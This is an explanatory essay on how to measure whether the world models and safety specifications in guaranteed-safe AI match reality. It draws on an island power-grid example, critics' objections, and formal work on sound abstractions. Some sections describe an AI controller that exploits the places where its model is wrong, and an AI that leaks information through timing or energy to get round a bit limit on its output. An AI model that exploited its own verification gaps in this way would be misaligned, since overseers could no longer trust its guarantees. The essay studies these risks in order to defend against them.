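# Measuring how well world models and safety specifications match reality in guaranteed-safe AI

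## What a safety proof assumes, and what a measure of those assumptions must do

Guaranteed-safe AI, or GS AI, is a family of proposals for AI systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, named the family and described the design common to several previously separate research agendas. They cite civil engineering as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures has since brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Today's AI developers rely mostly on testing, in which testers search a system for unsafe behaviour and the developer repairs what they find. A search that finds nothing puts no firm limit on how often the system will fail, especially in conditions unlike those of the test.

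The proposed design has three components besides the AI system. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines mathematically, in the world model's terms, which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. At best, this evidence is a proof that a machine can check.

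The world model in GS AI is outside the neural network, where people can read it and object to it. The term can be confusing because researchers also ask whether a neural network contains a world model. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, co-authors Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber compared the GS AI arrangement to a gate. The AI system proposes an action, which is carried out only if the verifier finds that the chance of a breach is below an agreed threshold.

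Much of this is familiar from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and circuits. In *Trustworthy AI* (2020), Jeannette Wing writes the traditional task as E, M ⊨ P, meaning that in environment E, system M satisfies property P. Including E makes the assumptions about the surroundings explicit. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry listed modelling the environment and writing the specification as two challenges separate from the computational work of verification. They noted that the boundary between a system and its environment was well defined in older successes such as device drivers, but doubted that anyone could even list all the variables for a car in rush-hour traffic. These problems did not start with AI. Seshia's earlier *Sciduction* (2012) warned that verification can miss bugs when the environment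 model is wrong, and that specifications are rarely complete.

### Definition 3.1

Under Definition 3.1 of the 2024 paper, a system counts as guaranteed safe if a world model, a specification and a verifier together supply a quantitative guarantee that meets three criteria:

1. The specification encodes the risks that society is prepared to accept, ideally after collective deliberation.
2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee (a proof, a bound on a probability or something comparable) that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
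3. The world model covers all future effects of the system and its environment that bear on the specification, and where feasible it errs towards covering too much.

A computer can determine whether a proof meets the criterion for the verifier. Deciding whether a specification meets its criterion takes political judgement, and whether a world model meets its criterion depends on physical reality.

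The difference is easy to see in the formal version, which the authors give in an appendix. Let S be the set of world states, A the actions open to the AI system and O the observations it can receive. A policy π turns the history of observations and actions into a probability distribution over the next action. The world model is a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)),

which takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state. It returns a set so that the modeller can leave open what she does not know. A specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and model, and the verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m). The system passes if the verifier's result lies in some permissible set. Both ψ and the verifier take π and m as their inputs. The real world is not among them, so if m misdescribes it, ψ(π, m) keeps exactly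 the value it had.

### A battery on a small grid

Suppose an island runs its own small power grid with one large battery. The frequency of an alternating-current grid falls when consumers draw more power than the generators supply, and rises when they draw less. Once a second, an AI controller reads the frequency and the battery's charge and sets how much power the battery feeds in or takes out.

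The world model here is a set of equations for how the frequency responds to an imbalance, plus assumptions about how fast demand can move, how often a generator fails and how promptly the battery obeys. The specification concerns the band from 49.5 to 50.5 hertz, which are the statutory limits in Britain according to the system operator NESO. Over 10,000 steps, a little under three hours, the chance that the frequency ever leaves the band must be at most 0.1%. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest probabilistic computation tree logic, a notation for statements about chance over time, as one way to write such requirements. In it the specification becomes

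P≤0.001 [ F≤10000 outside ],

or in words: the probability of reaching a state outside the band within 10,000 steps is no more than 0.001. The verifier delivers a proof that the controller satisfies this, relative to the model.

ARIA, a British agency that funds GS AI research, named grid balancing as a possible application in *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024). System operators have not adopted one AI method for coordinating devices at the edge of the grid because it lacks safety guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's announcement *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*. Operators also lack a detailed sense of how close their grids are to a blackout, so they keep extra fossil-fuel plants ready even when renewable power is available, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*.

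### What the proof settles and what it leaves open

If the proof passes the checker, the chance of leaving the band is at most one in a thousand across everything the model allows. Nobody has to trust the controller, the company that trained it or the software that found the proof to accept this. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of code, which people can read themselves.

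The 0.1% is different because somebody had to choose it. A year contains about 3,150 windows of 10,000 seconds. If every window had exactly the maximum allowed risk, the islanders should expect the frequency to leave the band in about three windows a year. It is up to them to decide whether that is tolerable.

The proof also assumes that the model matches the island. Demand may move faster than the modeller assumed, perhaps because she took her figures from two mild winters. People may override the controller, or change their habits because of it. Faults may occur in combinations that the model leaves out. Modo Energy, a firm that analyses energy storage, describes an event in Britain one 22 December, when an interconnector, a cable to a neighbouring grid, tripped while wind farms were generating more than 14 gigawatts. Few gas plants were running, so the grid had little inertia to slow a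 change in frequency, and the frequency dropped to 49.3 hertz. In response, batteries exported up to 1,226 megawatts for a full minute. A model that covered interconnector trips and low inertia separately, but never together, would have missed that event, and a proof based on that model would still have passed checking.

Grid operators already work with this division, with or without AI. According to a review on the website of Ofgem (2026), the British energy regulator, the national security standard defines a set of "secured events" that might hit the grid and limits on their effects, such as a minimum and a maximum frequency. If any of those events would break a limit, the operator has to change how it is running the system, but it has no such duty for events outside that set. The set of events serves roughly as a world model, and the limits serve as a specification.

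Even with a perfect model, "within limits" might be the wrong requirement. The British rules allow brief excursions if they are infrequent and the frequency returns to the band within 60 seconds. The island's specification counts every excursion, however short, so it could reject a controller that the British rules would accept. It could also accept a controller that drains the battery in the last second of the window, leaving the island with nothing in reserve for the next three hours. And because it covers only frequency, it could accept a controller that lets voltages drift.

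In the interview, Ammann said that GS AI's guarantees hold relative to the world model, which makes assumptions. She said the advantage is that these assumptions are stated openly, so critics can attack them.

### Scoring a verifier

Progress on the verifier is comparatively easy to score, and researchers do so every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on a contest among 13 tools that prove properties of neural networks. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for proving the property or finding a valid counterexample, scored nothing if it ran out of time, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers ran all the tools on machines of equal cost and published the results and scoring scripts. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems in the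 main track with one incorrect result. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955 answers that were wrong or lacked a counterexample, and finished with zero points.

The scoring is not fully reliable. The organisers generally do not know the right answers beforehand, so a false claim of proof can go undetected if no rival tool finds a counterexample. Some contributors therefore plant counterexamples that are hard to find, or build problems whose answers they know. Rounding in computer arithmetic also leaves a few borderline cases ambiguous. More machine-checking would remove some of this doubt. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs from the tools. *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026) reports that the main contests for software and hardware verification already require "witnesses", which are evidence that can be checked without repeating the whole verification.

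Nobody in the contest scored the properties themselves. One long-standing set of problems uses 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions, with ten properties that earlier researchers wrote. A tool gets full marks for proving a property whether or not the property captures safe flight. Another set, called cersyve, covers nine control tasks similar to the island's battery. Its contributors built the dynamics of each controlled system into the network file, so the tools received both the world model and the specification. The scoring does not check whether those dynamics match a physical system.

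### Mid-term and final exams

Funders would like a scoreboard of this kind for every part of a programme, because they must decide halfway through whether to keep paying and need a measure of progress that does not depend on the grant-holders' enthusiasm. DARPA, the American defence research agency, assesses each programme it considers using the *Heilmeier Catechism*, eight questions written by George Heilmeier, who ran the agency from 1975 to 1977. The last is "What are the mid-term and final 'exams' to check for success?" A version in the University of Mississippi's *Critical Questions for Research Proposals* adds "How will progress be measured?" According to The Learning Agency's *Does the Heilmeier Catechism Need a 2.0?*, the same questions have guided the choice of programmes at many agencies modelled on DARPA.

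A test for the island's verifier is easy to write. For example, the team could be required to show within 18 months that it can prove the 10,000-step bound for a controller of a stated size in under an hour. How to test the people who build the world model, or those who write the specification, is much less obvious.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world models from Level 0 (no model) to Level 5, according to how much safety each would grant "if successfully implemented". But a funder wants to measure whether the implementation succeeded. Level 3, for instance, requires that human experts have fully audited the model. Two Level 3 models of the island could still give different failure rates for generators, and the ranking provides no way to choose between them.

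In this reference, a crisp metric must pass five tests. The tests are our own working standard and don't come from DARPA or the GS AI literature.

1. Defined in advance. The people who set the metric fix the data, the formula and the pass mark before anyone submits a model. The organisers of VNN-COMP settled their rules in May and collected the tools in July.
2. Repeatable by another team. A second group with the same model and the same written procedure arrives at the same number, without having to ask the first group what it meant.
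3. Comparable across models. If one team models the island with differential equations and another trains a neural network, their scores mean the same thing.
4. Hard to game. The score rises only when the component improves. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, as a danger for safety specifications. It threatens a metric for a world model just as much.
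5. Tied to real-world safety. A better score gives good reason to expect fewer or milder accidents once the system is running.

The VNN-COMP score does well on most of these, though imperfectly. On gaming, Ladner and colleagues still list reducing how much tools are tuned to the contest as one of their aims. They have also not yet introduced scored problems designed for comparing one year with the next. How well the score reflects real-world safety depends entirely on the properties and models that contributors supply.

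For the island's world model, an obvious metric is its average error in forecasting the frequency one second ahead, over a month of readings that its builders have not seen. A funder could define this metric in advance, a rival team could reproduce the result, and anyone could use it to compare two models that make forecasts. But the month might include no generator failures, and then the score would show very little about how the model handles a failure. Critics of GS AI doubt that any metric for a world model or a specification can pass all five tests.

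## The case that these components have no crisp metric

Most published criticism of GS AI is about feasibility. Critics doubt that anyone can build a world model or write a specification good enough to support a guarantee. That is different from claiming that nobody could measure progress towards that goal. Fusion researchers, for example, knew how to measure energy gain for decades before any experiment broke even. Still, an argument that these components are too hard to score can draw much of its support from the critics' reasons for thinking they are too hard to build.

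### Hatfield-Dodds on moving the problem

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, said he likes formal verification and wants it in the portfolio of safety methods, but many papers claim too much for it. He distinguished four levels: the properties that should always hold, the specification of what a system does, the implementation that does it, and reality. Every kind of formal method has trouble with the gaps between these levels.

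His objection to GS AI is that with a world model, a specification and a verifier "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to convince him that the model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather researchers spent that time on direct threat modelling, which means listing people's worries and asking why each would or wouldn't be a problem. His other two arguments, that large networks are too big to verify and that verified software can't replace capable AI, have less to do with the model's fit to reality.

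Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds said this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro later replied that they had meant something much simpler, in which a biosafety board would keep a list of permitted sequences and the machine would be provably unable to make anything else. That proof looks feasible, but it would not show how well the board had chosen the sequences, so the reply tends to support the criticism that the problem has moved.

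Moving a problem can still be worthwhile. One commenter who works on GS AI agreed with most of the talk but continued that work because guarantees on each module confine the remaining error to the gap between model and world and the gap between specification and world. On the island, engineers could stop worrying about what the neural network might do within the model and concentrate on the equations and the frequency limits. Unfortunately, neither gap has a crisp metric.

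Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answered both the talk and an essay by Andrew Dickson. Hatfield-Dodds was not persuaded. In a comment in *All of Zac Hatfield-Dodds's Comments + Replies*, he complained that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains to argue that GS AI is feasible, but to the need for rigorous guarantees on current or near-future AI to argue that it is important. He admitted that these are often different advocates. He also called it "risible" to claim that anyone can build sound, useful models, or specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. He described the whole agenda as vaporware and asked for a demonstration project, on which he already had a bet.

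Another commenter thought it unfair to call a research agenda "vaporware" when its founding paper was less than a year old. But the request for a demonstration is relevant to measurement, because a demonstration tests the whole system at once. If it fails, the funder still has to work out which component caused the failure, and if it succeeds, that may only be because conditions happened to suit the world model.

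### Dickson on proofs and physical systems

Dickson argues mainly that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that any symbolic representation of the physical world will be severely simplified and uncertain.

Dickson illustrates this with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck on part of the landing system's computer design. The tool searched every state the design could reach, so it could rule out design errors for all legal inputs. The proof did not cover the descent through the atmosphere or what would happen if a transistor failed. Dickson cites an analysis of Mars missions in which programming and software failures made up about 20% of the total failure risk. About half of all Mars missions have failed, so eliminating every software failure would lower the failure rate to around 40%.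 These figures are averages over past missions, and software's share of the risk for Perseverance may have been quite different.

He next argues that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body over years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell of about two billion atoms. They chose a "minimal" cell to make the problem easier. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

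Even with perfect equations, a world model would need data on the initial state of the system it describes. Dickson points to a map of human brain tissue that Google scientists completed in 2024. It covers one cubic millimetre, about a millionth of a brain, and takes up 1.4 petabytes. People had proofread only a few hundred of its roughly 57,000 cells. He concludes that such data will not be available in the near term for most of the threats that matter.

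He also asks how a buyer would know that her machine is the one described in the proof. The wiring might differ from the drawings, or somebody might have added a back door. A fidelity score would therefore have to be specific to a particular installed system, because a score for the island's battery as designed is little evidence about the battery that was delivered.

### Whether Dickson attacks the right claim

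One reader objected that Dickson criticises Tegmark and Omohundro's boldest statements fairly reasonably, if uncharitably, but then treats the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues as though it were the same. The reader added that whether a synthesizer can make certain known pathogens is a far narrower question than whether arbitrary DNA could ever harm anyone. Simulating a body for years would answer the broader question, but nobody had proposed this.

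The objection is largely right. Dickson writes that advocates mostly expect proofs that "effectively guarantee failure rates of 0%", and he supports this with a passage from Tegmark and Omohundro. But Definition 3.1 in the 2024 paper allows a bound on a probability, and the paper's DNA example, which Dickson also quotes, requires only that the risk stay below a conservative bound. In a similar exchange some years earlier, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy told Hatfield-Dodds that he was attacking a strawman. The theorems she had in mind would rest on stated assumptions about the world, and engineers would track the differences between model and reality and make sure they were bounded or irrelevant.

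However, the weaker claim makes measurement more pressing. Dickson says he would find GS AI much more reasonable if its advocates only wanted rough estimates of failure rates. Once the claim is "at most 0.1%", as on the island, people will want to know how far the true rate could exceed that because of errors in the model. Kosoy's engineers would also need a way to find this out, and her comment doesn't name one.

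### A sound model of human psychology

Ammann describes GS AI as a way to use AI systems that may be able to model and exploit human psychology. A commenter on her reply, who has a background in program synthesis, asked her to sketch how to build a sound overapproximation of human psychology, meaning a model that allows for every way a person might react. The commenter also asked how to specify that an AI system must not exploit people. If the answer was to restrict such systems to tasks with formally verifiable solutions, the commenter asked what share of economically valuable work those tasks would cover.

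Another commenter's answer was to assume that people are safe from manipulation by any message shorter than N bits. Ammann had sketched a scheme in which each use of the AI system conveys at most one bit, so the rule would be to use it fewer than N times. This model of psychology is short and has only one number to measure, but the commenter acknowledged that nobody knows a good value for N. N probably depends on the period over which the bits arrive, and the AI system might also leak information through how long it takes to answer or how much energy it uses.

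It is hard to see how a test would determine N. If 1,000 bits from today's best persuader fail to persuade a hundred volunteers, that is evidence about today's persuader, but the model is supposed to cover a better one.

### The metric objection itself

Neither Hatfield-Dodds nor Dickson argues that progress on world models can't be measured. The closest argument came from a reader of Dickson's essay, in a discussion of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Researchers had proved part of it correct, assuming that aircraft respond properly to its advice and have no mechanical faults. The reader observed that an AI system could prefer plans that such proofs cover, but that a metric for when a model is "reliable" would still depend on decisions that can't be settled by proof.

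That remark is one sentence long. The fuller argument below is a reconstruction, which draws on the critics where they supply a premise.

### No answer key

The organisers of the neural-network verification contest can plant a counterexample and see which tools find it. A funder would need a model already known to be right to grade a world model in the same way.

In open domains no such model exists. Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson both make this point about biology, which they describe as partly unknown. Dickson adds that to decide whether a chatbot's answer could spread misinformation, a modeller would have to know who will read it and where they will repeat it, and that even a genuine photograph can mislead out of context. Another reader sees the same difficulty in software. A programmer can prove that her own program behaves as intended, but she has no obvious way to state, let alone prove,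 that its harmless-looking requests will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database.

People disagree about how detailed a model should be. After a container ship lost power and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, Omohundro cited the accident as a case for provably safe design. A reader replied that modelling the ship's power supply from basic physics is hopeless, and that modelling it with a circuit diagram is trivial because power sources on circuit diagrams never fail. Two teams that chose different levels of detail would produce models with few variables in common, so a funder couldn't compare them variable by variable.

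For specifications, the answer key would be a complete account of harm. Rohin Shah, replying to Hatfield-Dodds in an earlier discussion, doubted that researchers would ever get such clean safety properties, and preferred learned approximations that everyone assumes to be imperfect. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, tries to turn this kind of doubt into a theorem. Let O be whether a case is truly harmful and J what the specification implies about it. The entropy H(O) is the uncertainty about O in bits, and the mutual information I(O; J) is how much of that uncertainty disappears once J is known. Young's claim is that for any ambiguous, external concept

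I(O; J) < H(O),

so that some of the concept always escapes the specification.

The strict inequality depends on the premise that harm is ambiguous, as well as on the mathematics. By definition, I(O; J) = H(O) − H(O | J), where H(O | J) is the uncertainty that remains after consulting the specification, so the inequality is strict exactly when some uncertainty remains. The data-processing inequality, the general rule that Young invokes, gives only "less than or equal". The premise is plausible for harm in medicine and much less so for a frequency limit that a regulator has written down.

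Young is sceptical of specifications but proposes a metric for them, the ratio I(O; J)/H(O). A perfect specification would score 1. If half of all cases are harmful, H(O) is 1 bit, and a specification that misjudges one case in 10,000 at random scores about 0.9985. It gets the same score whether the misjudged cases are scratched paint or mass poisonings. Computing the ratio also requires an estimate of H(O), the entropy of harm. Young suggests estimating it from how often people disagree about ethical vignettes, but presents this as a long-term goal. A different group of people might well produce a different estimate.

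A world model can be scored without an answer key. Meteorologists have no perfect model of the atmosphere, but they score forecasts every day against the observed weather. The forecasting score for the island's world model works the same way. Anyone arguing that there is no crisp metric therefore has to show that observations are a poor substitute for an answer key.

### Ordinary data and rare failures

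One reading per second gives about 2.6 million readings a month. Suppose the island's model is usually off by 0.01 hertz when predicting the next reading. Once that month, an interconnector trips while inertia is low, a combination the model leaves out, and its predictions are off by 0.2 hertz for a full minute. This raises its average error for the month by less than 0.05%. A rival model with the same omission could achieve a lower average error by being 0.1% more accurate on quiet afternoons.

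The critics don't make this argument explicitly, but Hatfield-Dodds comes close when he says that many software bugs arise from "feature interactions", in which parts that work separately fail when combined. If the same is true of world models, testing the interconnector equations and the inertia equations one at a time won't find the problem either.

Scoring the model on a list of severe events would tie the metric more closely to safety, but the score would cover only the dangers that the list's writers thought of. Writing the list is the threat modelling that Hatfield-Dodds wanted in the first place, and if the list is good, much of the safety benefit comes from it. Scores would also be somewhat less comparable, because two countries with different lists would give the same model different scores. This approach works best where an institution can impose a single list, as the British grid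 standard does with its secured events.

### Conditions that change with the AI system

Testers measure a model's error in the situations they observe, and the controller partly determines which situations arise. Suppose the model assumes that the battery always responds within a fifth of a second, but the real battery is slower when it is cold and nearly empty. The old controller kept the charge above 30%, so the test data contain hardly any such moments and the model scores well. A new AI controller, trained to earn as much as the model permits, runs the battery nearly flat because this is profitable and safe according to the model. On winter nights, it therefore operates the battery in the conditions where the model is wrong.

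The premise comes from both sides of the debate. Omohundro argued that AI systems could follow the design rules that make bridges reliable and prove that they had followed them. A reader answered that those rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to fall could obey every rule and look for cases the rules don't cover. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practices would probably fail against a powerful adversary. In another comment, he explained that test statistics bound the chance of an error only if a system's actual use resembles the tests, and that attackers look for unusual cases.

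He gave the example of Rowhammer, an attack on computer memory. An attacker repeatedly reads certain memory cells, which can flip bits in neighbouring cells and let the attacker steal cryptographic keys. The usual digital model of a memory chip omits this effect. That model is almost perfectly accurate on ordinary programs, so a fidelity score based on them would not have revealed the problem.

Applying this to the scoring of world models is again a reconstruction, but it uses one of the proponents' favourite arguments against them. Dalrymple and colleagues hold that testing an AI system is inadequate in adversarial settings because the adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. If so, testing the world model should be inadequate for the same reason, at least when the AI system being controlled is the capable adversary.

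### A score that becomes a target

If funding depends on a published score, teams will work on raising the score. They may tune their models to the test month, or spend their effort on the quiet afternoons because those earn the points. This is Goodhart's law again, though none of the critics applies it to world models. Writing everything in formal notation does not protect against this. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, an essay by people who have written a lot of formal code, warns that such code can be sloppy too, and that this matters for anyone hoping to use formality to reinforce good reasoning in AI systems.

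Taken alone, this is the weakest part of the argument. Contest organisers routinely deal with gaming, and a grid produces new readings every month that no team has seen. Testing on new readings fails mainly for rare events. The island may have records of only three serious disturbances, and once every team has studied them, nobody can produce more on demand. Engineers could simulate new ones, but the simulator would be another world model whose accuracy has to be measured.

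The strength of the argument depends on the domain. Ammann doesn't propose GS AI for chatbots, and recommends it for areas with a solid scientific basis, such as electrical grids. There the answer key is less of a problem, but rare combinations and a controller that seeks out the model's mistakes remain problems. She also rejects the assumption behind the forecasting score, which rewards a model for closely predicting what happens next. She thinks a safety model can be vague, as long as it never rules out something that can happen.

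## The case that soundness, not accuracy, is what must be measured

Ammann agrees with critics that no model is a perfect copy of the world, but she argues that a guarantee doesn't need a perfect model. Her example is a model that specifies only that a temperature is below 50. A proof that relies only on that bound is valid whether the temperature is 12 or 49.

She argues that a guarantee needs a sound overapproximation, which is a model that allows every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more. The modeller can use probabilities where she knows the odds. Where she doesn't, she can use nondeterminism, listing what might happen without saying how likely it is, and the proof has to cover everything on the list. On the island, she may know from long records how often generators fail, so she gives failures a probability. She may have no idea when people will turn on their heaters,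 so she lets demand rise or fall at any speed up to a stated limit. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way because they doubt that anyone could build a model of it that is both readable and highly accurate.

This answers part of Dickson's objection about missing data, because a model that only sets limits on what can happen doesn't need the exact starting conditions that an exact prediction would. To show that a virus can't infect people, Ammann would compare every viral protein with every protein on the surface of human cells. For each pair, she would model whether the viral protein could help the virus enter, within a patch of cell membrane 100 nanometres in radius. That is far less work than simulating a whole body for years, though she admits that the larger biosecurity scheme she builds on it is beyond current capabilities. The check would also reject some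 helpful gene therapies, and it is sound only if viruses have no other way into cells, which the check itself can't establish.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, also concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish a world model's safety, but it gives a different reason: errors at any stage, from the first observations to the final feedback, can lead to unsafe decisions.

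### Only the variables that the specification uses

Dalrymple and colleagues add that a world model doesn't have to predict everything, and not all of its predictions have to be precise. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people use the AI system. One defender of GS AI pointed out that engineers can prove a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given magnitude without modelling the climate. Cryptographers can prove a protocol secure, under stated assumptions, without predicting what its users will do.

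A sceptic answered that the variables relevant to safety may depend on almost anything else, so predicting them could be as hard as predicting the world. He compared this to limiting a text predictor to lower-case text in scientific papers, which would hardly make it easier to build.

On the island, the frequency depends on demand, which depends on the weather, what is on television and the price of electricity. The modeller doesn't have to predict demand or model these influences if she has a limit on how fast demand can change. But that limit has to hold in every kind of weather and during every football final, so she has to be right about the fastest changes, where ordinary data are scarcest.

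### Sound abstraction

Dalrymple and colleagues define soundness in a footnote. Let X be the set of real states and let f : X → ΔX describe how reality moves, by giving a probability distribution over the next state. The model has a smaller set of states A and its own dynamics g : A → ΔA. A relation a : X → P(A) links each real state to the model states that describe it. The model is a sound abstraction if

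f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g.

On the left side of the formula, reality takes a step and we then describe the result in the model's terms. On the right, we first describe the present state in the same terms and then run the model for one step. The sign ⪯ means, roughly, that every outcome possible on the left is also possible on the right, so the model has a counterpart for everything that can happen in reality.

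*On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2026) defines soundness for a model that uses sets of probability distributions, which is closer to the GS AI world model. It divides a system's continuous states into a finite number of regions. For each region s and action a, the model contains a set Γ(s, a) of probability distributions over the next region. The model is sound if, for every safe state x in region s and every action a, the true distribution T(· | x, a) belongs to Γ(s, a). For states outside the safe set, the model stays where it is because the specification has already failed.

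A model is sound only if it contains the true distribution in every safe state. A model that does so in 99.9% of states is very accurate but still unsound, and a capable controller may operate mostly in the other 0.1%.

### A line that trips

Suppose a power line on the island has a true probability of 1% an hour of tripping, meaning that a protective switch disconnects it. That would be a terrible line, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. If p is the hourly probability, the chance of at least one trip in ten hours is

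1 − (1 − p)¹⁰,

which is 9.6% for the real line. Three modellers who don't know the true figure each set an upper limit on p, and the verifier calculates a bound from it.

| Highest hourly trip probability the model allows | Bound on the chance of a trip within ten hours | Sound? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 8.6% | No |
| 2% | 18.3% | Yes |
| 100% | 100% | Yes |

A score that treated each bound as a forecast would rank the first model highest, because it is closest to the truth, even though it is the only one that gives a false guarantee. The second model overstates the hourly risk by a factor of two, but its bound holds. The third is as sound as the second, but its bound is uninformative because the chance of a trip can never exceed 100%.

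Soundness therefore can't be the only measure. A model's tightness also matters, meaning how little a sound model allows beyond what can really happen. Suppose the islanders accept a risk of up to 15% in ten hours. The real line meets this requirement, but the verifier can't show it with the 2% model, so a safe system fails verification. Any limit between 1% and about 1.6% would be both sound and tight enough. A funder who rewarded only soundness would get models that allow everything, so she would have to require soundness first and then prefer the tightest of the models that pass. Without the soundness requirement, she would get models that allow only a single future.

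The example so far assumes that every hour is alike. Suppose instead that one hour in fifty is stormy, and that the chance of a trip is 30% in stormy hours and 0.4% in the others. The average is still about 1%, so two years of records would seem to support the 2% limit. But the true risk of a trip during a ten-hour storm is 97%, and the 2% model would put it at 18.3% at most. The modeller could fix this by setting a separate limit for storms, but only if she knows that storms matter.

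### Putting numbers on tightness and soundness

Tightness is the easier of the two to score. Gracia and Lahijanian define a model's "ambiguity diameter" as the greatest distance between any two distributions in the same set Γ(s, a), taken over all safe states and actions. They use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. If we place "working" and "tripped" one unit apart, the diameter is 0.02 for the model that allows any probability from 0 to 2% and 1 for the model that allows any probability at all.

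Anyone with the model can compute this score without data from the real system. But the score depends on how far apart the modeller places the states, so teams would have to agree on that beforehand. It is also a maximum, so one badly understood state determines it, even if the controller never reaches that state.

Gracia and Lahijanian found that adding detail to a model doesn't always tighten the safety bounds, and can even loosen them. They prove that the bounds converge on the true probability if the ambiguity diameter shrinks to zero as the regions get smaller. One recent kind of model, the set-valued MDP, meets this condition. The popular interval MDP, which gives each transition a lower and an upper probability, is not guaranteed to meet it. A programme that counted finer models as progress might therefore add detail without improving the bounds. Gracia and Lahijanian's example of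 a bound too loose for deployment is a self-driving car known only to be safe with a probability between 0.90 and 1.0.

Their theory assumes that the system is fully known, so the modeller can ensure that her model is sound. Something similar holds for software. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) deals with tools that analyse a program by tracking sets of possible values instead of running it on each input. The method scores each candidate tool by how far it is from being sound, and the score is zero once a verifier proves the tool sound. Soundness covers infinitely many cases, so in practice the method estimates the score from a weighted sample. This is close to the metric a GS AI funder would like, but it works because the operation being analysed is itself mathematical. A verifier cannot prove that a model is sound for a real power line.

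For physical systems, one option is to attach a confidence level to soundness, as a theorem in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) does. The modeller uses recorded runs of the real system to widen the model's probability intervals until the model covers the system with confidence 1 − α. The verifier then proves that, relative to the model, the system is safe with probability at least 1 − β. So, with probability at least 1 − α over the choice of recorded runs, the real system is safe with probability at least 1 − β. With α at 5% and β at 0.1%, the islanders would have 95% confidence that the system is safe with probability at least 99.9%.

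The theorem applies "in distribution", meaning future runs must come from the same conditions as the recorded ones. Runs recorded during two mild winters would support the guarantee only for mild winters.

### Sound models in open domains

Hatfield-Dodds objected to the idea that models can be both sound and useful. On Hatfield-Dodds's view, a modeller in an open domain who keeps widening her model's limits until she is sure of them will end up with a model that allows almost everything.

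Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, gives a reason to expect this, although he favours world models as a guard around neural networks. He argues that a safety model has to cover the human social world, because the unforeseen consequences of AI actions affect society as much as they affect physical objects. Theories in the natural sciences predict a great deal from a few assumptions and have fairly precise limits of validity, whereas theories in history, psychology and economics have fuzzy limits, and many imply that human behaviour is unpredictable. Worden suggests giving such theories broad probability distributions, which in the line-trip example would mean raising the limit from 2% towards 100%. He accepts that the guard may then block more of the AI system's actions.

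The sceptic who doubted that safety variables would be easier to predict also asked how anyone could get anything done while being conservative over a million models. The defender replied that people can be nearly certain of a partial description even when every complete one is improbable. If we pick a building at random, any particular floor plan may have less than a one-in-a-million chance of matching it, but the building almost certainly has a door and a roof.

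This is a good answer when the specification depends only on the door. The island's demand limit is a partial description of this kind, and the modeller can defend a figure for it by counting the heaters. The N-bit limit on messages is another, but the modeller has nothing similar to count when choosing N.

*Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the critics' dilemma as a theorem. The paper considers a robot about to carry out a fixed sequence of commands. The engineers have a simulator and a few measurements of how the real robot moves in a single step. They want to find a "tube", a region for each moment that is sure to contain the robot, and check whether the tube touches an obstacle.

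The proof starts from a point on the planned route with no measurement nearby. Two hypothetical robots can agree with all the measurements and differ only around that point, where one moves a distance *a* to the left and the other moves the same distance to the right. Because both robots fit the data, a sound tube has to contain both and must be at least 2*a* wide. The data don't limit *a*, so no finite width is enough. Once a plan leaves the measured region, engineers therefore can't have a sound tube of finite width without making assumptions about the simulator's error.

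Huang and colleagues' method, ForeReach, keeps soundness and finite width by assuming a limit on how quickly the simulator's error can change from one state to another. The user must supply this limit. Measurements can contradict it but can't confirm that it holds in states that weren't measured. In one experiment, the researchers deliberately supplied a limit about 32 times too small. The measurements did not contradict it, and the method certified a plan that ran into the obstacle.

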